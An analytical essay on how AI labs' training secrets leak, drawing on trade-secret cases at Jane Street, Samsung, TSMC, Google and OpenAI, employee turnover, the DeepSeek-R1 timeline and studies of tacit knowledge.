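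An AI lab that sued a former researcher would face the same dispute over what counts as skill and what counts as a secret. It would also have to tell the court what the secret was. Jane Street hid most of its description of the strategy in the public complaint and asked the judge to keep the two traders from seeing its fuller account. The judge agreed temporarily, but expected a later order to give them some access. Meanwhile, the press reported that there was a billion dollars a year to be made in Indian options, and a competitor that knew only that could start looking for the rest of the strategy.

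Jane Street noticed the alleged leak within about two months, an advantage that a lab would lack. A trading strategy earns less when someone else trades on it, so the firm can see the loss in its own accounts. A training technique, however, works just as well after a rival has copied it. The lab might notice that the rival's next model had improved, but independent research, more chips or better data could explain that equally well.

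### What trading firms rely on, and what California allows

| Protection | How trading firms use it | Whether a lab in California can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compete terms | People who leave must wait before joining a rival, often on pay | No, with narrow exceptions |
| Deferred pay | People who leave give up bonuses or shares they have not yet earned in full | Yes, but a rival can make up the loss |
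| Litigation | Firms sue former employees and their new employers | Yes, if the lab can identify the secret and show misuse |
| Small staff | Dozens or a few hundred people see a strategy | For a single technique, but hardly for the company |
| Low turnover | Few outside jobs pay as well | Only while rivals don't outbid it |

Non-compete terms would be the most useful of these to an AI lab, because training secrets go out of date quickly. At 15% annual turnover, about 50 people a year could take a current technique from a lab like Anthropic to a rival. If they all had to wait a year before joining, and the technique stayed valuable for only a year, most of what they knew would be worthless by the time they started. The wait doesn't depend on anyone's honesty or on detecting misuse. Without a wait, a rival needs little time to benefit, as the Jane Street case shows.

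California has refused to enforce non-competes since the nineteenth century, except in a few situations such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 its law has also covered contracts that employees signed in other states. Californian courts refuse to block a move on the grounds that the employee could not help using the old employer's secrets in the new job. English courts are more willing to enforce a reasonable restriction, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that London-based Google DeepMind had held some of its staff there to non-competes of up to a year. Two researchers with the same knowledge may therefore be free to join a rival at very different times, depending on which office they work in.

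Deferred pay is legal in California, and the labs already use it, typically by giving employees shares that vest over several years. Renaissance's version lets staff invest in its Medallion fund, which no rival can offer. An AI lab's shares are valuable, but a competitor can offer its own shares and enough cash to cover whatever a researcher gives up by leaving. Aschenbrenner imagined a Chinese lab offering $100 million to someone who knows all the secrets.

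Trading firms also compete hard for each other's employees. Bloomberg Law's *Millennium's Grunfeld Says Schonfeld Trying to 'Coerce' Move* (2026) reports that the hedge fund group Schonfeld is suing a Millennium portfolio manager for $11 million after he agreed to join it and then stayed at Millennium. High pay alone doesn't keep turnover low if competitors pay as much.

The threat of prison may deter more people than lawsuits do, but American prosecutors seldom bring criminal cases over stolen company secrets. Dolmetsch (2025), in *Quant Firm's $1 Billion Code Is Focus of Rare Criminal Case*, reports that prosecutors charged Richard Ho, a former trader at Headlands Technologies, with stealing components of its trading code. Headlands says it spent more than $1 billion developing that code. Ho pleaded not guilty and faced up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors can compare source code with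 the original, but theft would be much harder to prove if someone had remembered a method and rewritten it.

A small staff is the protection labs have most clearly given up. Managers at a company growing as fast as Anthropic can't know their employees as well as managers at Renaissance do. The company could still limit knowledge of a particular technique to 40 people, about as many as might know a single trading strategy.

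### Samsung's memory recipe

Chip makers resemble AI labs in a different way, because their most valuable secrets are recipes with hundreds of steps. Samsung's process recipe plans list the steps in order, with the machine and conditions for each. The plan for 18-nanometre DRAM, a kind of memory chip used in computers and phones, took five years and 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) to develop. In 2016 Samsung became the first company to make such chips.

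Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Indict Former Samsung Executive and Others for Leaking 'K-Semiconductor' Technology* describes a case that Korean prosecutors announced in December 2025. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese company that received 2.6 trillion won from a local government, began recruiting Samsung staff as soon as it started up in May 2016. Prosecutors say that a researcher who was about to join CXMT copied out hundreds of process steps. They charged ten people, five of them in custody, in addition to those charged earlier.

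The researcher, whom Korean reports call Park, made the copy by hand in September 2016. Diep (2025), in *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*, writes that Park used a company notebook because Park expected Samsung to notice any copied or photographed files. Park wrote about 600 steps on 12 pages. A system that monitors for large downloads would not have caught this. Twelve full pages of handwriting hold perhaps 3,000 words, or about 20 kilobytes, which happens to match the amount of sensitive information in Dean's definition of a privileged-access employee.

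The best evidence of the notes' value is the testimony of Jeon, a former Samsung manager who spent 28 years at the company and then planned equipment purchases for CXMT. A court sentenced him to seven years in prison in April 2026. He had denied everything at his trial but confessed on appeal in September. *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026), a Korean account of his testimony, reports him as saying that CXMT's first attempt at a recipe was poor. After Park arrived, the company quickly completed a plan of 615 steps and hardly changed their sequence again. In 2018 it spent 1.5 trillion won on equipment for a production line in a single order. Jeon said no company would take that risk without a recipe it knew would work, and that he was certain the recipe was Samsung's.

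Jeon was asking for a lighter sentence, so he had a reason to tell the court what it wanted to hear. Most of the other defendants say they knew of no stolen recipe and that former Samsung engineers developed the process by pooling their experience and memories. Some of that is surely true, because CXMT had hired many people who had done the work before. But Diep reports that CXMT's documents matched Samsung's by 98.2%, and it is hard to believe that engineers could recall 600 steps so exactly.

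CXMT had the notes within about four months of its founding but did not mass-produce the chips until 2023, seven years after Samsung. Tom's Hardware's *Former Samsung engineer accused of giving 10nm DRAM data to China's CXMT* suggests that the leaked secrets may have sped up China's progress, but nobody knows how long CXMT would have taken without them. It had other help too. According to *China's CXMT Stole Samsung's Semiconductor Technology* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2026), it bought patents originally from the German company Qimonda and hired people from several foreign chip makers. Prosecutors say it also obtained technology from SK Hynix, Samsung's Korean rival, through a subcontractor. CXMT's share of the DRAM market rose from 1% in 2022 to 7.6% in early 2026. Prosecutors estimate that the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won in sales in 2024 alone.

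Samsung had non-compete terms, but Financial News' *'Economic Spies' Undermining the Future* (2025) reports that CXMT got round them through a fake fertiliser company, which hired some of the engineers on paper. CXMT offered two to four times their previous salaries. A non-compete is of little use when the former employer can't find out where someone has gone, or when the new employer is in a country that won't enforce it. Park is still in China, despite an Interpol notice.

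For six years nobody outside the scheme seems to have known about the notes. Investigators found the evidence by accident in 2022, when they searched a server in a different case and it contained a presentation file with photographs of Samsung's recipe. The judges who sentenced Jeon doubted that Samsung had paid its employees enough for keeping its secrets, and counted this in his favour. Son and colleagues argue that Korea should rely less on punishment and more on bonuses, shares and careers that make senior researchers want to stay.

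### TSMC's 2-nanometre process

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, lost secrets from its newest process while still preparing it for production. Chen Li-ming had left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip-making machines, and wanted to win more orders from his old employer. 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026) describes how, from August 2023, he asked former colleagues to open internal files on their work laptops so that he could photograph the screens with his phone. Another TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, who had no permission to use the database, logged in with a colleague's password without the colleague's knowledge, photographed the files and sent Chen Li-ming the pictures.

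Neither man would have been on a list of people with authorised access, because one had left the company and the other was using someone else's account. Chen Li-ming needed only the help of old friends.

TSMC noticed irregularities and went to the authorities in July 2025, after the scheme had run for nearly two years. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) gives the verdict of April 2026:

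- Chen Li-ming received ten years in prison and Chen Wei-chieh six.
- Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, the colleagues who had opened files for Chen Li-ming, received three years and two years.
- Lu Yi-yin, a Tokyo Electron employee whom prosecutors accused of destroying evidence, received a suspended sentence of ten months.
- The Tokyo Electron subsidiary received a fine of NT$150 million (about $4.7 million), which the court may suspend if it pays the same sum to TSMC and the treasury.

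Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the two Chens' appeals on 30 July 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

No competing chip maker is known to have gained any time from this leak, and TSMC apparently kept its lead. The secrets concerned etching machines, and Chen used them to help Tokyo Electron improve its equipment. The company said it had found no evidence that the technology had reached third parties. TSMC's chairman told shareholders in June 2026 that relations with Tokyo Electron were still good, according to DIGITIMES's *日本熊本二廠2028年投產目標不變 魏哲家強調TEL仍是台積電優秀供應商* (2026). But investigators also found other TSMC secrets in the subsidiary's cloud storage, which is dangerous because the supplier also sells to TSMC's rivals.

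### Mansfield's survey of industrial leaks

Court cases show how secrets leak but not how often, because most secrets never end up in court. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield tried to measure how quickly companies' secrets normally leak, in what he called the first systematic study of the question. Using data from 100 American firms, he found that rivals generally knew of a company's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally learned in detail what it was and how it worked within about a year.

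The first figure measures the delay from the decision to begin development, and the second from the time the new product or process exists. If a project takes three years, rivals will therefore tend to hear about it before it is half finished, and to have the details about a year after it is complete.

Mansfield found that processes leaked somewhat more slowly than products. A competitor can buy a product and take it apart, but it can't easily inspect a process inside a rival's factory. The gap was smaller than one might expect because competitors also learn about processes from employees who change jobs, from conversations between engineers and through suppliers, as happened when information passed from TSMC to Tokyo Electron. A training recipe is a process, so one might expect it to leak more slowly than Mansfield's average.

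His figures imply a much higher leak rate than the spy cases do. If 350 people know a technique, it has an even chance of reaching a rival within a year, and employees are the only channel, the rate would be about 2,000 leaks per million people per year, more than twice the Los Alamos rate. Some leaks must come from suppliers and from rivals' study of the product, so the rate for employees alone would be lower.

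The survey is old and relied on what companies knew or believed about their rivals. It also measured when information reached rivals, which may be well before they can use it. Still, the Samsung case fits its findings closely. The company's new process was in a departing researcher's notebook the same year it went into production.

### Why some of these secrets kept their value

The number of people with access does not distinguish the successes from the failures. Around a hundred people could read all of Renaissance's code, and the firm stayed ahead even though two of them allegedly used it elsewhere. Samsung lost most of its recipe through one person who copied it by hand.

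The clearest difference between the two is how fast the secret changed. Renaissance's researchers revised their code continually, so anyone who left took a version that was already going out of date. Samsung's recipe was still worth using seven years after Park copied it. AI labs are much more like Renaissance in this respect, because they replace important techniques within a year or two.

It also mattered whether the owner could discover the leak and act on it. Jane Street noticed within weeks and could sue a company in its own city. TSMC took nearly two years, but everyone involved was within reach of Taiwanese courts. Samsung learned of its loss by chance after six years, by which time CXMT had built a factory that Korean courts could not close. A lab whose researcher joined a competitor in San Francisco could at least go to court, if it ever learned that she had used its methods. If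 she joined a Chinese competitor, the lab would be in Samsung's position, with no court at home able to shut the competitor down.

The effect of pay is harder to judge because these cases don't isolate it. Renaissance made leaving very expensive, while CXMT could double an engineer's salary and still spend far less than the recipe had cost to develop. Pay at the leading labs is closer to Renaissance's, but their competitors can afford to match it, and in California a researcher who accepts such an offer doesn't have to wait before starting work.

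## How recipe knowledge has left AI labs so far

People stole recipes from Samsung and TSMC by copying them by hand or photographing screens. AI labs have had similar thefts, but the known cases account for little of what rivals have learned. Rivals have learned more from conversations, job changes and the labs' own announcements, and they have worked out much of the rest themselves.

### Talk and press reports

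OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 but withheld its size, architecture, training data and methods from the technical report. That June the programmer George Hotz said on a podcast that GPT-4 combined eight models of 220 billion parameters each. In July the research firm SemiAnalysis published a fuller description. It reported that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, and used 16 "experts", sub-networks of which only two process any given token. Hotz and SemiAnalysis disagreed about the number of experts, but their parameter totals differ by only a few per cent, which would be expected if both had heard the same fact second-hand. OpenAI did not confirm the figures, but in March 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also gave 1.8 trillion parameters as the size of OpenAI's largest model.

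OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to *How useful is the information you get*, a May 2026 post by Buck and Anders from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The architecture therefore stayed unpublished for about eleven months after the model existed. If all of the roughly 280 people credited in the technical report knew it, one leak in that time comes to roughly 3,900 per million people per year, more than four times the rate for spies at Los Alamos, and the rate would be higher if fewer of them knew. But like Stellar Wind, GPT-4's architecture is a well-known case partly because it leaked.

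The leak helped rivals less than its detail suggests. Google researchers had already published the mixture-of-experts design for language models in 2017. Competitors learned that OpenAI had made it work at a very large scale, along with some numbers, but much less about how the company had chosen and filtered its data.

News of OpenAI's work on reasoning leaked before the company released it. In November 2023, days after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, Reuters reported that staff had warned the directors about a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project was now called Strawberry and involved a special way of post-training models. Its source said that few people even inside OpenAI knew how Strawberry worked. OpenAI released the result as o1 that September.

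For ten months, outsiders knew the project's name and rough purpose but not its method. OpenAI had about 770 employees when the name came out, and far fewer must have understood the method. By Pozen's test, a single news story turned Q* from a deep secret into a shallow one. Rivals could then start looking for it, though few seem to have known what to look for. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about this kind of training, which would mean OpenAI underestimated the value of its secret.

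Information also leaks through private conversations, which are less visible than press leaks. Buck writes that researchers at the labs occasionally volunteer things to him that seem to be leaks of important proprietary information. He also hears good gossip about one company from friends at another, since some labs closely track rumours about their competitors. Even if he repeats none of it, gossip he hears this way has already reached a competitor, and the lab it concerns cannot count how often that happens.

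### Theft from Google and xAI

The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. He uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During the same period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own AI company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

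According to the indictment, Ding evaded Google's checks for copied files by pasting the material into a note-taking app on his work laptop and converting the notes into PDFs before uploading them. Google didn't notice suspicious uploads until December 2023, about 19 months after the thefts began. Nobody has published how many engineers could open those files, but Ding apparently needed no accomplice to get them.

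The files covered Google's chips, the networking hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one machine. A rival could have used them to build better infrastructure, but they did not include a training recipe and would have revealed little about Google's data mixture or reinforcement learning. This is the most thoroughly proven theft from a frontier developer, but it is weak evidence about how well labs can keep recipes secret.

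The Ding case is also weaker evidence of espionage than it first appeared. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The judge upheld the theft counts. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

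Each theft count against Ding carried up to ten years in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that he received a year minus a day, two years of supervised release, a $2,500 fine and an order to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing and that the State Department has since put sanctions on his business network. A Taiwanese court gave Chen Li-ming ten years for photographing TSMC's files. Ding's sentence would do little to deter a researcher weighing a large offer against the risk of prosecution in San Francisco.

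The dispute between OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is more relevant because it concerns the technology behind xAI's Grok models. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that in July he had sold about $7 million of its shares, then copied confidential files to a personal device shortly before resigning. In September Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

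That month xAI also sued OpenAI itself, alleging a campaign to obtain xAI's secrets by hiring its staff. OpenAI denied it. In February 2026 Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to revise it. xAI had described former employees taking files, but had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI told them to do so or used what they took. A lab that can prove an engineer copied its files may therefore still have no case against the rival that hired him. To get one, it needs evidence from inside the rival, which is hard to get.

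### The recording device at OpenAI

Only one recent prosecution of a frontier lab employee resembles traditional spying. On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* describes him as an engineer on a product team, accused of hiding a recorder in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. Kanchwala's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* reports that, according to prosecutors, he had no authority to enter that room.

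The allegations have grown since the arrest. AsiaOne reports that a member of the Saudi royal family was in regular contact with Alfozan and tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan's wife and infant son left for Saudi Arabia in October on business-class tickets bought by a Saudi military official (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). They told the court that he had Saudi backing and might flee (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing*, 2026). In November they added that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026).

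Alfozan's lawyer disputes much of this. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, quotes a defence motion saying that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the motion assumed without support that their investigation was complete. A federal magistrate judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November, over their objection. The charge concerns the recorder, and no court has ruled on whether he planted it.

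If the allegations are true, a count of people who know the recipe would not capture this kind of leak. A product engineer might have had access to a good deal of code through OpenAI's shared repository, but he would probably not be counted among the people who designed the training. The recorder would have picked up conversations between executives, which are more likely to cover plans, results and main ideas than data filters. It would also have made every visitor to that room an unwitting source, and limiting the number of people with access to the files would not have prevented that.

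Foreign services can also try to place spies in a lab. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic warns in the filing for its share sale that applicants using false identities have targeted the company, and that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its staff. The filing does not show that any such applicant got a job on a training team. But a model in which loyal employees turn at a steady yearly rate doesn't account for people who are already spies when they join, as Fuchs was when he reached Los Alamos.

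### Researchers who change employers

Lawful job moves have probably carried more working knowledge between labs than all the known thefts. SignalFire reported in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of its hires after two years, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. At those rates, about 11% of such employees left Anthropic each year and about 18% left OpenAI, so the 15% used earlier as an illustration was reasonable for the industry and a little high for Anthropic. Of the 350 or so people at Anthropic with working knowledge of an important technique, about 37 would leave each year at the 11% rate, and more than 60 would leave at OpenAI's rate.

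Not all departing employees go to a competitor, and movement between labs is uneven. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. These figures cover engineers in general, and researchers with the most valuable knowledge may move more often because rivals recruit them more aggressively.

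By 2026 the moves included some very senior people. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Google lost two of its best-known researchers to rivals in one month that summer. Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, went to Anthropic. Shazeer helped invent the transformer and was one of the technical leaders of Google's Gemini models. If anyone knows a whole recipe, it is someone in that position. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up Thinking Machines within a year and returned to OpenAI, and a researcher who goes back like this can combine the methods of both labs.

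Meta tried to acquire such knowledge by hiring many people from rival labs. A list of 44 people in its new superintelligence group, which circulated in July 2025 and which Meta did not confirm, showed about 40% from OpenAI and 20% from DeepMind. That would be roughly 18 and 9 people, enough to know a large share of the important techniques at either lab. Yet about nine months after the hiring, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) still described Meta's next-generation model as forthcoming. Some of the hires had left by then or left soon after. Many things can delay a model, but hiring people who knew the methods evidently did not let Meta produce one right away.

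Trade-secret law lets a researcher who changes labs use her general skill, but not take code, documents, notes or photographs. It can also protect a secret she has only memorised, though in practice her old employer can prove only that she took files. Suppose she worked on a data mixture with extra scientific text and saw it perform worse than one with extra code. At her next job she can avoid proposing the worse mixture without disclosing anything. That saves her new employer an expensive run, and no court could distinguish her decision from good judgement.

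Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns hardware as well as software, but it raises the same question of what employees may share with a rival. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, according to Axios, and Apple alleges that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to draw confidential information out of job applicants. If so, a rival can learn something from an interview even when the candidate doesn't change jobs. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Says Apple Has Only Itself to Blame in Trade-Secret Fight* reports OpenAI's response that Apple encourages staff to do company work through personal cloud accounts, then escorts leavers out at once, without time to separate their files from Apple's. One former employee says he opened Apple documents after leaving only because old colleagues kept asking him for help. A lab that lets its researchers work on personal devices could face the same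 defence if it sued.

### The four months from o1 to DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 a Chinese lab published a reasoning model roughly as good as OpenAI's. Many people took the lab's speed as proof that the training recipe had leaked.

| Date | Event | What rivals could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases an early version of o1 | Large-scale reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason at length, and more training and longer thinking both improve results |
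| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek opens a preview of its own reasoning model | A second lab has found a method that works |
| Late November 2024 | Alibaba releases a preview of its reasoning model QwQ, with weights | A third lab has too |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3, an ordinary language model, with a detailed report | The base from which DeepSeek trained R1 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, and Moonshot announces Kimi k1.5 | Two working methods, each described in a paper |

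The first entry, in which OpenAI itself announced the headline idea, matters most. The announcement included charts showing that the idea kept working as the company used more computing power. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, where one success shows others that the feat is possible and leads them to put effort into repeating it. Several labs did so within months of o1, sometimes with several times less computing power. Epoch AI roughly estimates that R1 used 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and, more speculatively, that o1 used ten times as many.

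Published research supplied much of the rest. DeepSeek trained R1 with a method called group relative policy optimisation, which it had described in a paper in February 2024, seven months before o1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, a program checks them, and each answer *i* receives an advantage that compares its score *r* with the others:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*)

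Suppose the model writes 16 answers, and the 4 correct ones score 1 while the rest score 0. Subtracting the mean (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.43) gives each correct answer about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning in the correct answers more likely. DeepSeek applied this directly to V3's base model, and the share of problems the model solved on a hard American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. The formula was already public by then. It was still uncertain whether such a simple method would work on a large model, but o1 had made that much more plausible.

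DeepSeek also reported in its paper that it had tried grading each step of the model's reasoning and searching through branching lines of thought, and that neither worked well at scale. Both were popular guesses about how o1 worked. People with a copy of OpenAI's recipe would presumably have skipped experiments that OpenAI had already ruled out. The failed attempts are therefore an argument against a detailed leak, but they don't exclude a vague one. A single remark that "you only need to check the final answer" could have saved months of work without leaving any evidence in a paper.

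There is little sign that DeepSeek learned much from former OpenAI staff on its payroll. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. Some of the company's researchers surely had friends in San Francisco, though, who could have mentioned something useful.

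A lab can also gain abilities from a rival's model by training its own model on the rival's outputs. This is usually called distillation, and it doesn't require anyone to reveal the recipe. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. DeepSeek answered in a later version of its paper, published in *Nature*, that it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, but that V3's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI had shown users only summaries of o1's reasoning, so rivals could not simply copy the full reasoning.

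Distillation has helped some labs since then. Epoch AI notes that 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to pass its reasoning skills to smaller models, and that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. It concludes that distillation can make a tenfold gap in computing power several times smaller, but probably can't close it. Labs still have to build tasks and run reinforcement learning themselves. Distillation looks like a minor cause of the jump in R1's first stage of training.

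Independent rediscovery has better support. Moonshot published its report on Kimi k1.5 the same day R1 came out, and Moonshot had also dropped step-by-step grading and search in favour of simpler reinforcement learning. Either both companies received the same hint, or capable teams with good base models tend to arrive at the same answer. No one suspects a leak in an earlier example. According to Buck and Anders, people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more data, before DeepMind published them in 2022.

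DeepSeek's preview appeared ten weeks after o1, which is very little time to choose a method, build the tasks and train a model, so its reasoning work had probably begun before OpenAI announced anything. The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek had most of the parts from public research and its own work, and learned from o1's release which of them to focus on. A leak may have contributed to its choice of direction, but the four months can be explained without one.

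### How far ahead an insider is

Leaks are hard to count, so some researchers instead estimate how far lab insiders' knowledge is ahead of public knowledge. Buck and Anders ask how many months of future public information would be as useful as what someone learns by working at a frontier lab. Buck estimates about 2.5 months, close to the median estimate of the lab employees he has asked.

This can't be read as a measure of how long a training secret lasts, because he is judging what would help him make AI safer. He thinks the most important thing insiders know is how to train models to behave well, and that changes in architecture and algorithms have historically mattered least. He is also unusually well informed for an outsider. And he is comparing one company's secrets with the next 2.5 months of news and rumour about the whole field, since an Anthropic employee still has to wait to hear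 about OpenAI. A rival that wants a data mixture might trade several months of news for it, since even developers who release their models' weights usually keep their data mixtures secret.

Buck does argue that the labs have little "secret sauce" in general. His main evidence is that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are not far behind closed ones, despite being trained with less computing power and worse data. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged by about three months on average. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models, which include most of the best open ones, had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In April 2026 it described the open-weight lag as roughly constant.

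Some factors make the gap overstate how well labs have kept their recipes secret, and others make it understate this. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so part of the gap would remain even if every rival had every complete recipe. But distillation lets a developer match a model's scores without understanding how its maker trained it, so, as Buck and Anders point out, open-weight developers' methods are probably further behind than their benchmark results. The gap is also measured from the day a closed model goes on sale, when its methods may already be several months old.

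Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more of their computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. If they were getting working recipes from leaks, they could skip many of those experiments. They may also be testing their own ideas, but so much experimentation suggests that what they learn from American labs is incomplete.

### Whether a lead of months is worth having

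One could argue that these secrets are barely kept. GPT-4's architecture was in print less than four months after its release, and rivals approached o1 in ten weeks and roughly matched it in four months. Rumours spread between companies, dozens of people with working knowledge leave each year, and the courts rarely stop them. On this view, stricter access rules would slow a lab's own researchers to protect ideas that competitors will have by the end of the year anyway.

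That argument covers only the time after release, but OpenAI had already had the reasoning method for some time by then. Reuters named Q* in November 2023, and DeepSeek published R1 fourteen months later. If an important technique stays valuable for a year or two, OpenAI kept this one to itself for at least half of its useful life, and possibly nearly all of it. The industrial companies Mansfield studied generally lost the details of a new process in about a year, so OpenAI did no worse than they did, even though far more people wanted its secret.

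Whether a lead of a few months is worth guarding also depends on how much a lab can do with it. In 2024 OpenAI used its lead to sell a better product. Buck and Anders expect competition to shrink such leads in the near term, because a lab can no longer risk keeping its best model unreleased for seven months. They think the trend could reverse if one company's AI systems greatly speed up its research, since a lab confident of its lead would have less reason to release anything. That lab would then make far more progress in two months than it does now, and a rival that obtained the recipe at the start of that period would gain much more than DeepSeek could have gained from a tip about o1.

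## Whether one leak is enough for a rival to copy the recipe

Using the leak formula to judge a lab's secrets means assuming that a single disclosure loses them. That was nearly true of Ultra, because one sentence might have led Germany to replace Enigma. It is less obvious for a training recipe, because a rival that hears something about it still has to build a model. If 350 people know an important technique, one of them may well talk within a few years, but the damage depends on how much the listeners can do with what they hear.

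### What fits in a kilobyte

Dean says stealing a frontier model's weights means moving about 2 terabytes out of a lab, while he thinks a kilobyte a month could carry important algorithmic secrets. He puts the difference at around a million times, but by his own figures it is two billion. A kilobyte is about 165 words, which takes little more than a minute to say. Two terabytes would fill a one-gigabit internet connection for almost four and a half hours, and a lab that monitors its network has a chance of noticing.

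Some valuable findings are much shorter than a kilobyte. An invented example is "Grade only the final answer, drop the problems that the model always gets right, and use more code than science in pretraining." That is 22 words, and developers have learned each of the three things in it through expensive training runs.

Even learning only that something is possible can help a rival. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts the bomb's feasibility among its most important secrets. Governments didn't know whether a bomb would take years or decades to build, and one that gave up too early would have wasted its money. The Soviet Union expanded its programme in 1942, after spies reported that other countries were working on a bomb, and again after Hiroshima showed that a bomb could be built.

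Suppose a lab has ten ideas for improving its reasoning models, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test. Testing them in random order takes five and a half months on average until the lab finds the one that works. If someone tells the lab that one of the ten works, the search takes just as long, but its managers can fund it without fearing that it will find nothing. If someone tells the lab which idea works, it needs only one month.

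A hint can also show a rival which public information matters. American scientists published an article on their creation of neptunium, which decays into plutonium. According to Ord, Soviet physicists found the article only three years later, after espionage had drawn their attention to plutonium.

### Copying a laser

A rival that knows what to do may still be unable to do it. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied how the ability to build a new gas laser, the TEA laser, spread from the Canadian defence laboratory that had invented it to seven British laboratories (*The TEA Set*, 1974). The laser was small and cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. The Canadians had kept the laser secret for two years, but by the time the British laboratories were trying to build it, they were publishing papers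 about it and receiving visitors from all over the world.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had each learned from another with a working laser, through visits, phone calls or people who changed jobs. In four of the twelve main transfers of knowledge, someone moved to another laboratory for a long period. One group outside Collins's sample made what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't find out why the copy failed, and gave up.

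The builders often didn't know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a large capacitor, a part that stores electric charge. The wire from the capacitor to the top electrode had to be short for the laser to work, but the circuit diagram, though correct, didn't give its length. Someone who had only the diagram would naturally put such a heavy object on the bench, which made the wire too long. Anyone who had visited a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

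Written instructions could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes, which gave the impression that builders had to cut them very precisely. One group found this impossible. Another built a working laser with electrodes it had filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory built one with pieces of aluminium banister rail. Collins thinks the unsuccessful group could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to others.

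*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a longer delay. Russian physicists had measured sapphire's quality factor, which indicates how slowly its vibrations die away. Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat the measurement, partly because they lacked the tacit knowledge.

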